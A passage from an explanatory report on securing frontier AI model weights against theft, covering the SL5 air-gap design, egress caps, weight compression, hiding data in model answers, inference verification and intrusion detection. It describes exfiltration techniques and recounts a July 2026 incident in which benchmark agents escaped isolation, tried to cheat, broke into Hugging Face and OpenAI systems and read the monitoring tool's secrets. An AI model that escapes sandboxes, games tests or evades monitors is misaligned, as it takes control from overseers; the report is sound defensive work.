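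Another problem is that *p* and *d* are not independent. Suppose 900 ordinary attackers and 100 working for states are all after the same weights. Ordinary attackers get in 20% of the time, and defenders cut off 60% of those who do. State attackers get in 90% of the time, and defenders cut off 20%. Of the 270 attackers who get in, defenders cut off 47%, and the other 144 steal the weights. Now the lab hardens its systems, so that ordinary attackers get in 2% of the time and state attackers 80%. Thefts fall by about half, to 71. But the share of intruders cut off also falls, to 27%, even though the monitoring is as good as before, because most intruders are now state attackers, who are harder to cut off. Nine in ten of the remaining thefts are by states.

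The best next step in this example depends on the attacker. Against ordinary criminals, the lab was right to begin with prevention, since *p* was 0.2 and 1 − *d* was 0.4. Against states, both are now 0.8, so the model gives no reason to prefer either step. Lowering *p* much further against a state takes a different kind of prevention from patching and login checks.

### An air gap around the weights

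*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft design from the SL5 Task Force, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is written as additions to a standard NIST catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what is new. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

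The outer boundary is an air gap. The lab develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. That network may join several buildings through encrypted links. Two devices from different manufacturers encrypt the traffic on each link in turn, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are inside this network, each in a single building. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings all need the weights, so they happen in the enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Experiments, including those a model designs and codes itself, run outside the enclaves on confined machines with few privileges. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave.

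The draft also proposes changes to the chips. In most AI servers, an accelerator (the chip that does the model's arithmetic) takes instructions from a host computer, and an attacker who controls the host can often reach the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control which memory the host can read, without the host being able to override it. The accelerator would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt the results before the host can access them. Accelerators would also check one another's identity, using keys built in at the factory, before exchanging data.

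The buildings follow US government rules for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. They have interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes require them. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that an eavesdropper may be able to use to reconstruct information, so racks that process the protected weights need 100 decibels of shielding, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Two people must approve operations on the weights, at least one of them from the highest level.

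This design brings back the perimeter that Google and Forrester gave up around 2010, but it also addresses Kindervag's complaint about weak security inside the perimeter. An intruder who reaches the isolated network still faces the enclave's boundary, and one who takes over a host still can't read the accelerator's memory. A dishonest custodian can't move the weights alone. Thiergart and colleagues assume that any part may fail, and they use that assumption to build a stronger form of prevention.

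Some of the design doesn't exist yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's own processor, and the protections Nvidia and other manufacturers sell don't cover physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. The draft has two possible remedies. An accelerator could refuse any sequence of operations the lab has not approved, or the lab could restrict it to large blocks of operations that engineers have checked as a whole. Security features have to be designed into a chip before it is made, so a lab that wants them in 2028 has to persuade the manufacturers well before then.

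An air gap also keeps a model from serving customers directly, because the public can't reach anything on the isolated network. A lab that wants to sell access has to run another copy elsewhere, under weaker protection, and that copy becomes the easier target. The design therefore suits a model that the lab keeps to itself, which is largely what Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. Their main case is a lab approaching fully automated AI research, where a model is worth more for its research inside the company than for serving customers.

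### Insiders, suppliers and slower research

Requiring two people protects well against a single bad employee. Suppose 20 people have the highest clearance and each has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one does is 18%, but the chance that at least two do is only 1.7%. This assumes that the recruitments are independent, but a service that has recruited one person can ask her which colleagues are in debt or unhappy, so the chance of two is higher when the attacker is a patient state.

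Vetting would have to lower that 1%, and a company can't investigate people the way a government can. The draft uses a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The lab would check the form against sources a private employer may lawfully consult, add interviews at the upper levels, and repeat the check every 18 months at the bottom level and every 13 months at the top. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation to a government clearance, but they leave open whether it is enough. They are also unsure how far the laws of California and Illinois allow the monitoring they want, and how to vet foreign staff to the same standard.

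Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate research, all AI developers show that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, couldn't use that access to contribute much to a catastrophe. It would be hard to meet this standard with ordinary access controls, because someone senior can usually order an administrator to change them. A hardware-enforced two-person rule comes closer. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model as an insider, though this version of their draft has no measures specific to that threat and relies on the overlap with defences against states.

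Suppliers are harder to guard against. An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can put a back door beneath every other safeguard. Under the draft, the lab tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them, inspects critical parts with methods such as X-rays and imposes its security requirements on subcontractors. Sampling is good at catching a flaw that every chip shares, but it can easily miss a few altered chips. If ten accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 carry a back door and the lab examines 100, there is about a 10% chance that the sample includes any of the ten, and the examiners might still miss the alteration. Buying from several manufacturers would help, but few companies make advanced AI accelerators.

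The SolarWinds attack is a useful test of the rest of the design. The supplier's signature would not have been enough to get the compromised update into a weight enclave, because the lab tests and signs outside software itself. Its testers could easily have missed the back door, which was inactive at first. The air gap would have been a better defense, since the back door could not have contacted the intruders.

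Even an isolated network has to take in the enormous amounts of outside data and code that models need, any of which may carry an attack. The draft sends all outside data to separate staging systems, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. An attacker may therefore find it easier to corrupt a model in an SL5 facility than to steal it. Replacing public software with internal tools makes the lab less dependent on outside developers, but fewer people use and test the replacements, so flaws may remain longer.

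Researchers would feel the delays most. The draft bars network connections between weight enclaves in different buildings, so anything larger than the outgoing data cap has to travel on encrypted disks. A lab that trains one model across several sites normally exchanges updates over a network throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become infeasible, and they offer only a speculative alternative for one kind of training, in which the sites exchange updates once a day by courier. Inside an enclave, researchers could no longer work by writing a few lines of code, running them and looking at the result. Much safety research would suffer too, because it involves probing the newest model directly, and interpretability researchers need to read the weights themselves. The draft still allows quick prototyping on the rest of the isolated network, and some experiments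 can use less sensitive models.

The financial cost would also be large. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published a proposal linked to the RAND report for a national programme to make SL5 available within two or three years. The proposal puts the cost of full-scale secure data centres, which the government would own, at tens of billions of dollars. According to the proposal, companies won't pay for this alone because each bears only part of the harm if somebody steals or corrupts its model, and a company that invests heavily in security loses ground to competitors that don't.

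According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, predicted that companies would probably abandon their plans for strong security because of the cost, and noted that every company's safety policy explicitly allows this.

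### Can a lab hold out against a state?

People who use the term "state-proof" seriously mean a probability, not an absolute guarantee. Suppose it means a 90% chance that a model's weights stay secure for two years against an operation that a leading state puts among its top priorities. Spread evenly, that allows about a 0.4% risk of theft each month.

Sceptics, including some of the experts RAND interviewed, think labs cannot prevent the theft of any file in daily use. A lab could lock an old design document in a vault, but it has to load the weights onto thousands of chips, which process them unencrypted and which engineers have to maintain. An attacker can spend years looking for a way in through staff, suppliers, buildings or software.

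Some sceptics also expect that companies would never accept the isolation and supplier rules that SL5 requires, and would settle for weaker versions under the same name. This is plausible, given how few organisations finish even a zero trust programme. Some of them conclude that labs should put more effort into limiting the harm after a theft, but a company that won't admit its defences may fail is unlikely to plan well for that either.

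In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that preventing theft is sometimes worth the difficulty, and he thinks weights are a good thing to protect. The large size of the file and the small number of systems that need to read it support his view. He is answering people who believe that protection against states is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worth the effort. He calls their view reasonable and accepts that attackers have great advantages, giving the example of Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

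People who believe SL5 is reachable also point out that RAND's 2024 judgement that it was impossible applied to the technology of the time. IFP's proposal likewise says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's top operations. It treats this as a reason to start building, first with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile published by the research training programme MATS, Thiergart's team is already building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. She runs an organisation devoted to reaching SL5, so she has an interest in its being possible. Testing a mock data centre against a long attack by government hackers would give both sides better evidence than anything now public. IFP's proposal includes quarterly exercises of roughly this kind, in which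 attackers would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials.

A defence can also be valuable without stopping the strongest state. If stealing the weights took one of a leading state's few top-priority operations, that state would have to give up another target, and criminal groups and less capable states would probably fail. Fewer actors might then hold a copy, which matters a great deal if the danger comes from the least responsible of them, but less if it comes from one rival state gaining the same model.

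Anthropic's current position leaves this question open. It cited RAND's conclusion about SL5 in February 2026, and its July 2026 policy recommends protection roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry, even for models that could automate AI research. But SL4 is meant to protect only against the standard operations of state-backed groups, and a model that could automate AI research seems likely to attract their top-priority operations. The policy partly allows for this by tying the required protection to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so that requirement could rise.

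Anthropic has promised research on unconventional approaches to security, which it calls moonshots. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), it had chosen two projects and begun work on them by April 2026. In the goals it published in May, Anthropic (2026) explained that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it.

The SL5 Task Force, which is trying to build SL5, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. OpenAI has said it expects automated researchers by 2028. That is also the earliest year in which the Task Force hopes to have SL5 ready, and a lab might then need another six months to switch it on.

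## Can limits on outgoing data stop a thief who is already inside?

A lab that won't have an SL5 facility in time can still adopt one part of the design, a cap on how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. A thief who has taken over those machines needs all or most of the weight file, while customers need only the model's answers, which are tiny. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte model is as large as some 330 million answers. If the cap allows little more data than the answers require, the thief has to send the file out under the same limit, which takes time.

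### How long a theft takes

The time a theft takes depends on three quantities:

time to steal = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × bandwidth the thief can use unnoticed)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. For a model of one terabyte, the formula gives these times:

| Bandwidth the thief can use | File at full size | File compressed 16-fold |
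|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 72 days |

The lab has little control over size and compression, since it picks the model's size for other reasons and the thief does the compressing. It can cap outgoing bandwidth, but the cap sets only the thief's maximum speed. A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out customers' answers, and somebody would notice the failed requests. A careful thief therefore uses a small share and takes longer. A thief who can get the entire file out before anyone reacts has no reason to be careful, and a cap hinders this kind of thief most.

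### From a forum post to Anthropic's network

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, posted on a forum for AI safety researchers, Greenblatt (2024) made a detailed case for caps on outgoing data. He expected specialists to know the basic idea already, so he focused on how the total text a lab's best model produces compares in size with the model itself. Labs at the time trained on roughly 20 tokens per weight. If customers used vastly more tokens than that, the lab would probably do better to shift some of its spending from running the model to training a stronger one, so he guessed that output and weights might be of similar size.

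Greenblatt applied the guess to a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights. If the model wrote a short book for every person on earth, it would produce about 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, the text would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, it would be as large as the weights. His colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token in an experiment on small open models, but Greenblatt thought a tenth of a bit was unlikely without further measures.

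Greenblatt put the chance at about 25% that a cap could cheaply ensure that nobody gets the weights out without physically breaching the data centre, and at about 60% that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. He added that he was no security expert and had written the post in about four hours. In a later note he called the strategy somewhat less compelling because labs, OpenAI in particular, had begun to favour smaller models. However, newer models do much of their work in long chains of reasoning that the customer never needs to receive, so a smaller share of what they generate has to leave the data centre.

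Anthropic adopted such a limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls" first among the main additions to the company's security. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments where the weights are kept, and security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. Anthropic described the controls as more experimental than most of its other measures, which it called established practice.

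Anthropic said that setting limits had already helped it detect and respond to intrusions, because its engineers had to find out which data were leaving and why. It hoped to gain more over time by lowering the limits until a thief would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even after badly compromising its systems. It also saw the limits as preparation in case it had to move weights to an air-gapped network.

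The document doesn't give the rate or estimate how long a theft would take, so outsiders can't place Anthropic's limit in the table above. Withholding the rate is reasonable, since a thief who knew it could stay just under it. A more serious problem is that the limit may not apply to partners who run Anthropic's models. The controls Anthropic lists as required of them include multifactor login, code review, audit logs and penetration tests, but not an egress limit. The list is a summary, so a partner may have one anyway. ASL-3 also doesn't cover the most patient attackers, meaning sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target Anthropic specifically.

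Little public information has appeared since then. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* still placed the limit in Anthropic's network, not in hardware. Anthropic staff have meanwhile helped to write two research papers that could make much tighter limits practical. One is on checking a model's answers for hidden data, and the other is on shrinking the answers. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg's undated list of projects for people who want to start new organisations, includes the design of new network protocols for inference servers.

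### How small a thief can make the file

Engineers who compress a model for everyday use usually stop at about fourfold because they need it to run quickly afterwards. A thief can go much further, shrinking the file until the model barely works, then stealing it and repairing the model with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress a model this way in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

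The compression method cuts each layer's weights into short groups and clusters similar groups together. The compressed file stores a table with one typical group per cluster and, for each group, only its cluster's number. The method then repeats this procedure on the remaining error, up to four times in all. To undo the compression, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the tables and then trains the model further on public text.

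The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. Before compression, it scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Brown and colleagues compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. The repaired model scored 54.9%. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed file. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

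The results on a larger model were worse. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, and even at 3 bits, about fivefold compression, it lost five points. But this model got only 50 million tokens of repair, a twentieth as much, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of less repair.

Brown and colleagues suspect that large models are easier to compress. On Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, the compressed weights stayed close to the originals down to a tenth of a bit per weight, which would be 160-fold compression. They did not have the resources to test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. The low end of their 16-fold to 100-fold range therefore rests on one small model, and the high end on a measure of numerical error. A lab setting a cap would be sensible to allow for 16-fold compression. It is not known whether 100-fold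 works on a frontier model, and a lab that wrongly assumes it doesn't could set its cap too high.

These compression factors count from 16 bits per weight, but labs often run models that they have already rounded to 8 or 4 bits. This helps the defender, because a thief could compress a terabyte of 4-bit weights only about three- or fourfold further at the same final quality.

To see what compression does to a whole attack, Brown and colleagues imagined a thief who controls the servers of a public service with 100 million daily users. The model has 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes. The lab inspects outgoing traffic, so he has to hide the data inside normal-looking answers to fake accounts that he controls, up to 200,000 of them. He can use at most a tenth of the bits those accounts receive. With every assumption at its upper limit, their inputs give the following times:

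| What each account receives per day | File at full size | File compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Also one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

They assumed that the lab has a 0.1% chance of detecting the thief on any given day. For text alone, his chance of finishing undetected is then about 0.2% if the weights are full size and 83% if they are compressed 32-fold. They acknowledge that the fixed daily chance is a weak point, since a thief who moves more data should be easier to spot. Compressing the weights 32-fold is also ambitious. The closest they tested, 28-fold on the small model, lowered its MMLU score by eight points. Compression would also use computing power on the lab's own servers, which might give the thief away.

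The type of output matters even more than the compression. A cap that suits a text service no longer works once the service streams video. Brown and colleagues suggest that a lab could keep the language model on separate servers with a low-bandwidth connection and let other machines turn its text into voice and pictures. This protects the language model but leaves the models that generate the voice and pictures on a high-bandwidth connection.

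### Making stolen pieces useless to each other

If a theft takes weeks, the lab can change the weights while the thief is copying them, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, multiplying by 3 and then by 4 gives the same result as multiplying by 6 and then by 2. If the thief copies the 3 on Monday and the lab changes the numbers overnight, he copies the 2 on Tuesday, and his model multiplies by 6 where it should multiply by 12.

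Brown and colleagues tested a version of this idea, which Buck Shlegeris had proposed in 2023, on the parts of a model that decide which earlier words matter for the next one. Each of these parts multiplies two tables of weights. The lab can transform one table and apply the inverse transformation to the other without changing their product or the model's output.

The defence has a weakness that Shlegeris had pointed out. A thief who gets both tables from the same period can multiply them. The product never changes, so the thief can use it to work out a standard form that is the same every week. He still has to turn that form into usable weights. In a test on one layer of a model with 1.5 billion weights, Brown and colleagues did this by inserting the standard form into a weaker model and training for a few dozen steps. Recovering a whole model this way was much harder. The defence may still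 slow a thief who has to collect scattered fragments, but a lab shouldn't count on it against one who can take matching tables.

They also tried to make weights harder to compress by training a model to keep its rows of numbers different from one another. This made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger, which would add about a week at most to the 72 days in the first table. They preferred a hidden watermark, which helps trace a stolen copy but doesn't stop the theft.

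### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who must send weights disguised as answers could first try sending them as long strings of numbers. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes having a language model score how predictable each outgoing message is, so that messages unlike normal text stand out. A more skilled thief can get round the filter by hiding the data in text that reads naturally.

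He can do this because a model's answers are partly random. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the server uses a random number to pick one. Where "big" and "large" are equally likely, a thief who controls the server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. A long answer can carry many of these bits without looking odd to the reader.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's answers. Given the same prompt, model and seed (the starting value for the server's random numbers), an honest server should pick the same tokens again. A separate machine reruns the model over the finished answer and checks each token against the one an honest server would have picked. This takes less computing time than writing the answer did,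 because a model can read a finished text all at once, typically three to ten times as fast as it writes one.

Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so reruns sometimes disagree even when nobody has tampered with the output. The check has to tolerate these differences, and a thief can hide data in that tolerance. Rinberg and colleagues measured this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model this way over a connection that carries a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

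If the thief also compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size, those 200 days shrink to 12.5. The false alarm rate is unclear, since the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. Per million checks, that means up to 10,000 false alarms or only 100. A security team could probably use a tool that raised 100, but would learn to ignore one that raised 10,000.

The checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, so the lab has another system to protect. That system can be locked down much more tightly than an inference server, because it has no customers and needs to send out little besides alarms. The scheme checks only the model's answers, so it won't catch a thief who gets the weights out another way, such as through the server's logs or software updates. It also gives no protection if the model's intended behaviour reveals its weights.

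Verification and a cap on outgoing data help against different kinds of theft. A thief who doesn't mind getting caught can ignore the verifier, fill the connection with raw data and hope to finish before anyone reacts. The cap slows him down. The cap matters less against a thief who wants to stay hidden for months, because he wouldn't use most of the bandwidth anyway, but the verifier limits how much he can hide in each answer.

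### Shrinking the answers so the cap can be tighter

A lab can't cap outgoing data below what its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. By these estimates, if a cap were the only defense, a thief who used all of the allowed traffic could take the model in about a day.

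That may be optimistic. His estimate starts from a trillion tokens a day passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, at two bytes per token. That comes to 2 terabytes, not the half a terabyte he gives. With the sum corrected and his other assumptions unchanged, OpenAI's output is 4 terabytes a day, and the cap would delay a thief by six hours. A reader who replied to the post collected other public figures and put both daily output per data centre and model size between 1 and 10 terabytes. These are all outsiders' guesses, but they all suggest that output and weights are now similar in size, so a plain cap on a large public service wouldn't delay a thief for long.

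The remedy is to compress the answers before they leave and expand them outside the boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) tests three ways to do this, each of which needs a smaller, less sensitive model there.

The simplest method reproduces the original text exactly. The small model predicts the next token, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the prediction, which is very little where the text is predictable. With a general model, this compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Small add-on modules trained for particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, reduced that to 9%. This method could work today, but both sides would need to do extra computing.

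Customers rarely need exact wording, so the large model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On mathematics and coding problems, this shrank answers to about 3% of their original size with no loss of accuracy.

The third method resembles the game of twenty questions. A small model, Anthropic's Haiku, attempts the problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model, Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The protected side can run an identical copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so they don't have to cross the boundary. Only the ten answers leave, at one bit each, compared with about 18,000 bits for a typical full answer to a hard mathematics problem.

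Rinberg and colleagues measured how often this corrected Haiku on problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right. The rate was 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the gain didn't depend on Opus, however. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did as well or better on three of the eight tests, and Opus's answers never added more than about nine percentage points. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 10.8% alone and 6.9% with Opus's help. The method shows how few bits an idea can take, but Rinberg says it isn't ready for production.

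If stealing the weights takes one day under a plain cap, as he estimates, it would take about ten days with the exact method and about a month with the rewriting method. Both figures assume the thief does not compress the weights. Compressing them 16-fold would cut the ten days to 15 hours.

### A cap in hardware

The SL5 Task Force's draft avoids most of this difficulty because its design does not serve the public. It caps outgoing data at the boundary of the weight enclave, on a network that is already isolated. The rule falls under a control in the NIST catalogue called "Prevent Exfiltration", numbered SC-7(10). Hardware enforces the cap, since an intruder could reconfigure software. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt, but the design also includes monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden data.

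The control depends on the protected models being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, as Thiergart and colleagues state in their draft. They tell labs whose outputs are too large to find other controls, but they don't name any that would do the same job. They also don't set specific limits, because these depend on the size of the model and the attackers a lab has in mind.

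Suppose a lab wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take two years, by which time it expects to have retired the model. If a thief could compress the weights 16-fold, the lab would have to cap outgoing data at roughly 1 kilobyte per second, or about 14 million words a day. A thousand researchers could each receive 14,000 words a day under that cap, more than most people would want to read. A public service that sends out a terabyte a day would need a cap over 10,000 times higher.

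Inside the lab, a single AI agent writing 40 words a second without pause would use up about a quarter of that cap, and a lab that automates its research may run thousands of agents. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping most of this traffic inside the enclave, for example by moving the systems that need a lot of the model's output into it. The lab can also remove the model's reasoning from what it sends out, combine results before sending them, or let the protected model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside carry out.

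The two-year figure holds only if the lab can end the theft by taking the model off its servers. A thief who has copied 60% of the file by then probably can't do much with it. But he can keep copying if the lab uses the model for longer or if he can reach a stored copy.

### Where a cap stops working

Caps look weakest where a lab has good reasons to move the whole file. A lab that opens a new data centre has to send it the model, and a backup is another full copy. At 1 kilobyte per second, one legitimate copy would take 32 years, so the lab needs another route for large transfers, and an intruder will look for it. For weight enclaves, the draft proposes using encrypted disks under guard. A lab that allows exceptions over the network has to watch each one closely, because a thief could use it to take a full copy too. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its security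 controls in general among its unfinished tasks.

The cap also has to cover all sites combined. A thief who controls ten data centres, each with its own limit, can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in a tenth of the time. Ten thousand compromised servers with separate limits would be worse still, which is why Rinberg and colleagues use a leak spread over many machines as their example of a theft too fast for people to stop. A lab that serves its model through several cloud companies needs a limit at every one of them, and its protection is only as strong as the weakest limit. This makes the gap in Anthropic's list of partner controls worth noticing.

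Limits on outgoing data can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a whole frontier model fits on one small enough for a pocket. Karvonen observes that weights can leave a data centre only physically or through its internet connection, so closing the connection forces a thief to take them out physically. Greenblatt considers that a big win because a spy on the other side of the world then has to recruit or send somebody. It is a smaller win if the attacker is a state with people already in the building.

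Small models are the hardest to protect with limits on outgoing data. Labs sell cheaper versions of their best models that are many times smaller and write far more text, so a thief has less to steal and more traffic to hide it in. The extreme case is a private add-on module of 10 to 200 megabytes that a customer has trained for an open model. Rinberg estimated from the habits of about 20 colleagues that a team like theirs receives around 0.7 gigabytes of answers a day. At that rate, a thief could take the module in between 20 minutes and 8 hours.

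An intruder who doesn't take the file can still use the lab's servers to run the model without supervision for as long as he stays undetected. Greenblatt considers this a serious problem, though much less bad than a stolen copy. Greenblatt also thinks it would be hard for a thief to train a smaller imitation inside the data centre and steal that, because the training would take many chips a long time. A cap does not protect against distillation through the public interface, because it has to let the model's answers through.

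### A preventive control for a breached network

An egress limit is a preventive control, but it assumes a breach because engineers design it for an intruder who already controls the servers. It keeps the weights file from leaving, and the hardware version works without an alarm. Having an egress limit therefore doesn't show that a lab invests in detecting intruders.

In the simple model of theft, *p* × (1 − *d*), a cap on outgoing data does not change *p*, the chance of entry, but raises *d*, the chance that the theft fails after entry. If a hardware cap makes copying the weights take longer than the model's working life, it does this even when the lab's monitoring never notices anything. A looser limit, like the one Anthropic described in 2025, only slows the copying, so the lab has to notice the unusual traffic and block it before the copy is complete. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second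 and a thief who can compress the file 16-fold, the lab would have 17 hours.

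## How quickly have AI companies noticed intrusions?

If a lab's cap on outgoing data means that copying the weights takes 17 hours, the lab has to detect and stop a thief within that time. Companies have published few details about how quickly they do this, and most of those details concern the summer of 2026.

### The race against the copy

Detection prevents a theft only when:

time to notice + time to cut off < time to send the weights out

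The time to notice a theft runs from when the file begins to leave. A thief usually has to find the weights first, but one with the right engineer's login may need very little preparation. In the worst case, he starts sending the weights on the day he arrives, so the time to notice equals his dwell time. Mandiant's median dwell time in 2025 was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. The table compares those medians with the times needed to send a one-terabyte model, assuming that defenders cut off the transfer as soon as they notice the intruder.

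| Bandwidth and file | Time to send | Lab notices after 14 days | Lab notices after 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second, compressed 16-fold | 17 hours | Too late | Too late |
| 1 megabyte per second, full size | 11.6 days | Too late | Too late |
| 10 kilobytes per second, compressed 16-fold | 72 days | In time | Too late |
| 10 kilobytes per second, full size | 3.2 years | In time | In time |

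Half of all intruders stay longer than the median, so a company that would catch the typical intruder in time could still catch others too late. How quickly the security team must respond depends largely on the cap on outgoing data. At 10 kilobytes per second, a team that takes a month to notice an intrusion can still stop the theft, but at 1 megabyte per second it has to notice and stop it within hours, including at night and on weekends.

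Labs also need time to stop an intrusion after an alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test its models' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test, and others later attacked OpenAI's own machines. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its monitoring tool raised an alert about the attack on its own machines at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. A lab that takes five and a half hours to respond would have to notice a 17-hour theft within about the first 11 and a half hours to interrupt it.

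During those five and a half hours, at 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys. This was less than three hours after the alert, and some of the secrets belonged to the monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to stop the tool from detecting the intrusion, but an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have had a reason to try.

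### How a lab watches for a theft

The most direct evidence of a theft is an unexpected read of a weight file. A lab can have its storage system log every person and program that opens the file, then compare each entry with its planned jobs. But legitimate jobs open these files all the time. If 5,000 legitimate jobs read weights each day and a rule wrongly flags 1% of them, the security team gets 50 false alarms a day, or more than 18,000 a year, and perhaps one real theft. A weight enclave makes the log far more useful because only a few approved programs run there.

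A lab can also measure how much data leaves, and where it goes, without looking at the contents. Hugging Face used such records after the July intrusion to rule out bulk copying from an internal database, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report by the technology firm noze. Inspecting the contents is harder because intruders can encode them. The agents in the July intrusion did so, and an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they had worked out the encoding. Volume checks, however, miss a thief who sends only a little each day.

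Decoys avoid the problem of legitimate use because nobody has a reason to touch them. A lab might leave a fake weight file with a tempting name on a server, or a fake password in a configuration file, and treat any use of either as an alarm. OpenAI's agents might well have tried to use a decoy password. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked them and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI is now adding decoys to its research systems. Decoys work less well against an employee who knows which files are fake, or a thief who goes straight to the real weights.

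Failed attempts can also help companies notice an intrusion, if somebody looks at them. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that monitoring systems often classify blocked attacks as informational. In this incident, defences blocked many attempts over several days and nobody reacted. Kaspersky is a security company that sells monitoring, but its advice to raise an alert's priority when blocked attempts pile up is easy to follow.

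Insiders are harder to catch because their access is genuine. Monitoring software can flag activity that doesn't fit an employee's role or past habits, such as an engineer suddenly opening models she has never worked on. But a careful insider would take the weights as part of a task she is supposed to do. For AI agents, a lab can also monitor the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI aims to have other models read this reasoning wherever an agent has tools.

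All of these methods produce more alerts than people can read, so companies have begun to use language models to set aside the routine ones and connect those that seem to belong to one intrusion. This suits attacks that leave many faint traces, each of which looks harmless alone. Someone must still be on duty to receive the results.

### Why research clusters are hard to watch

Unusual activity stands out on a server that answers customers, because the server does much the same thing all day. On a research cluster, hundreds of people start jobs of their own design, install unfamiliar software and move copies of models that take up terabytes, so a rule that flags anything unusual would flag much of the research.

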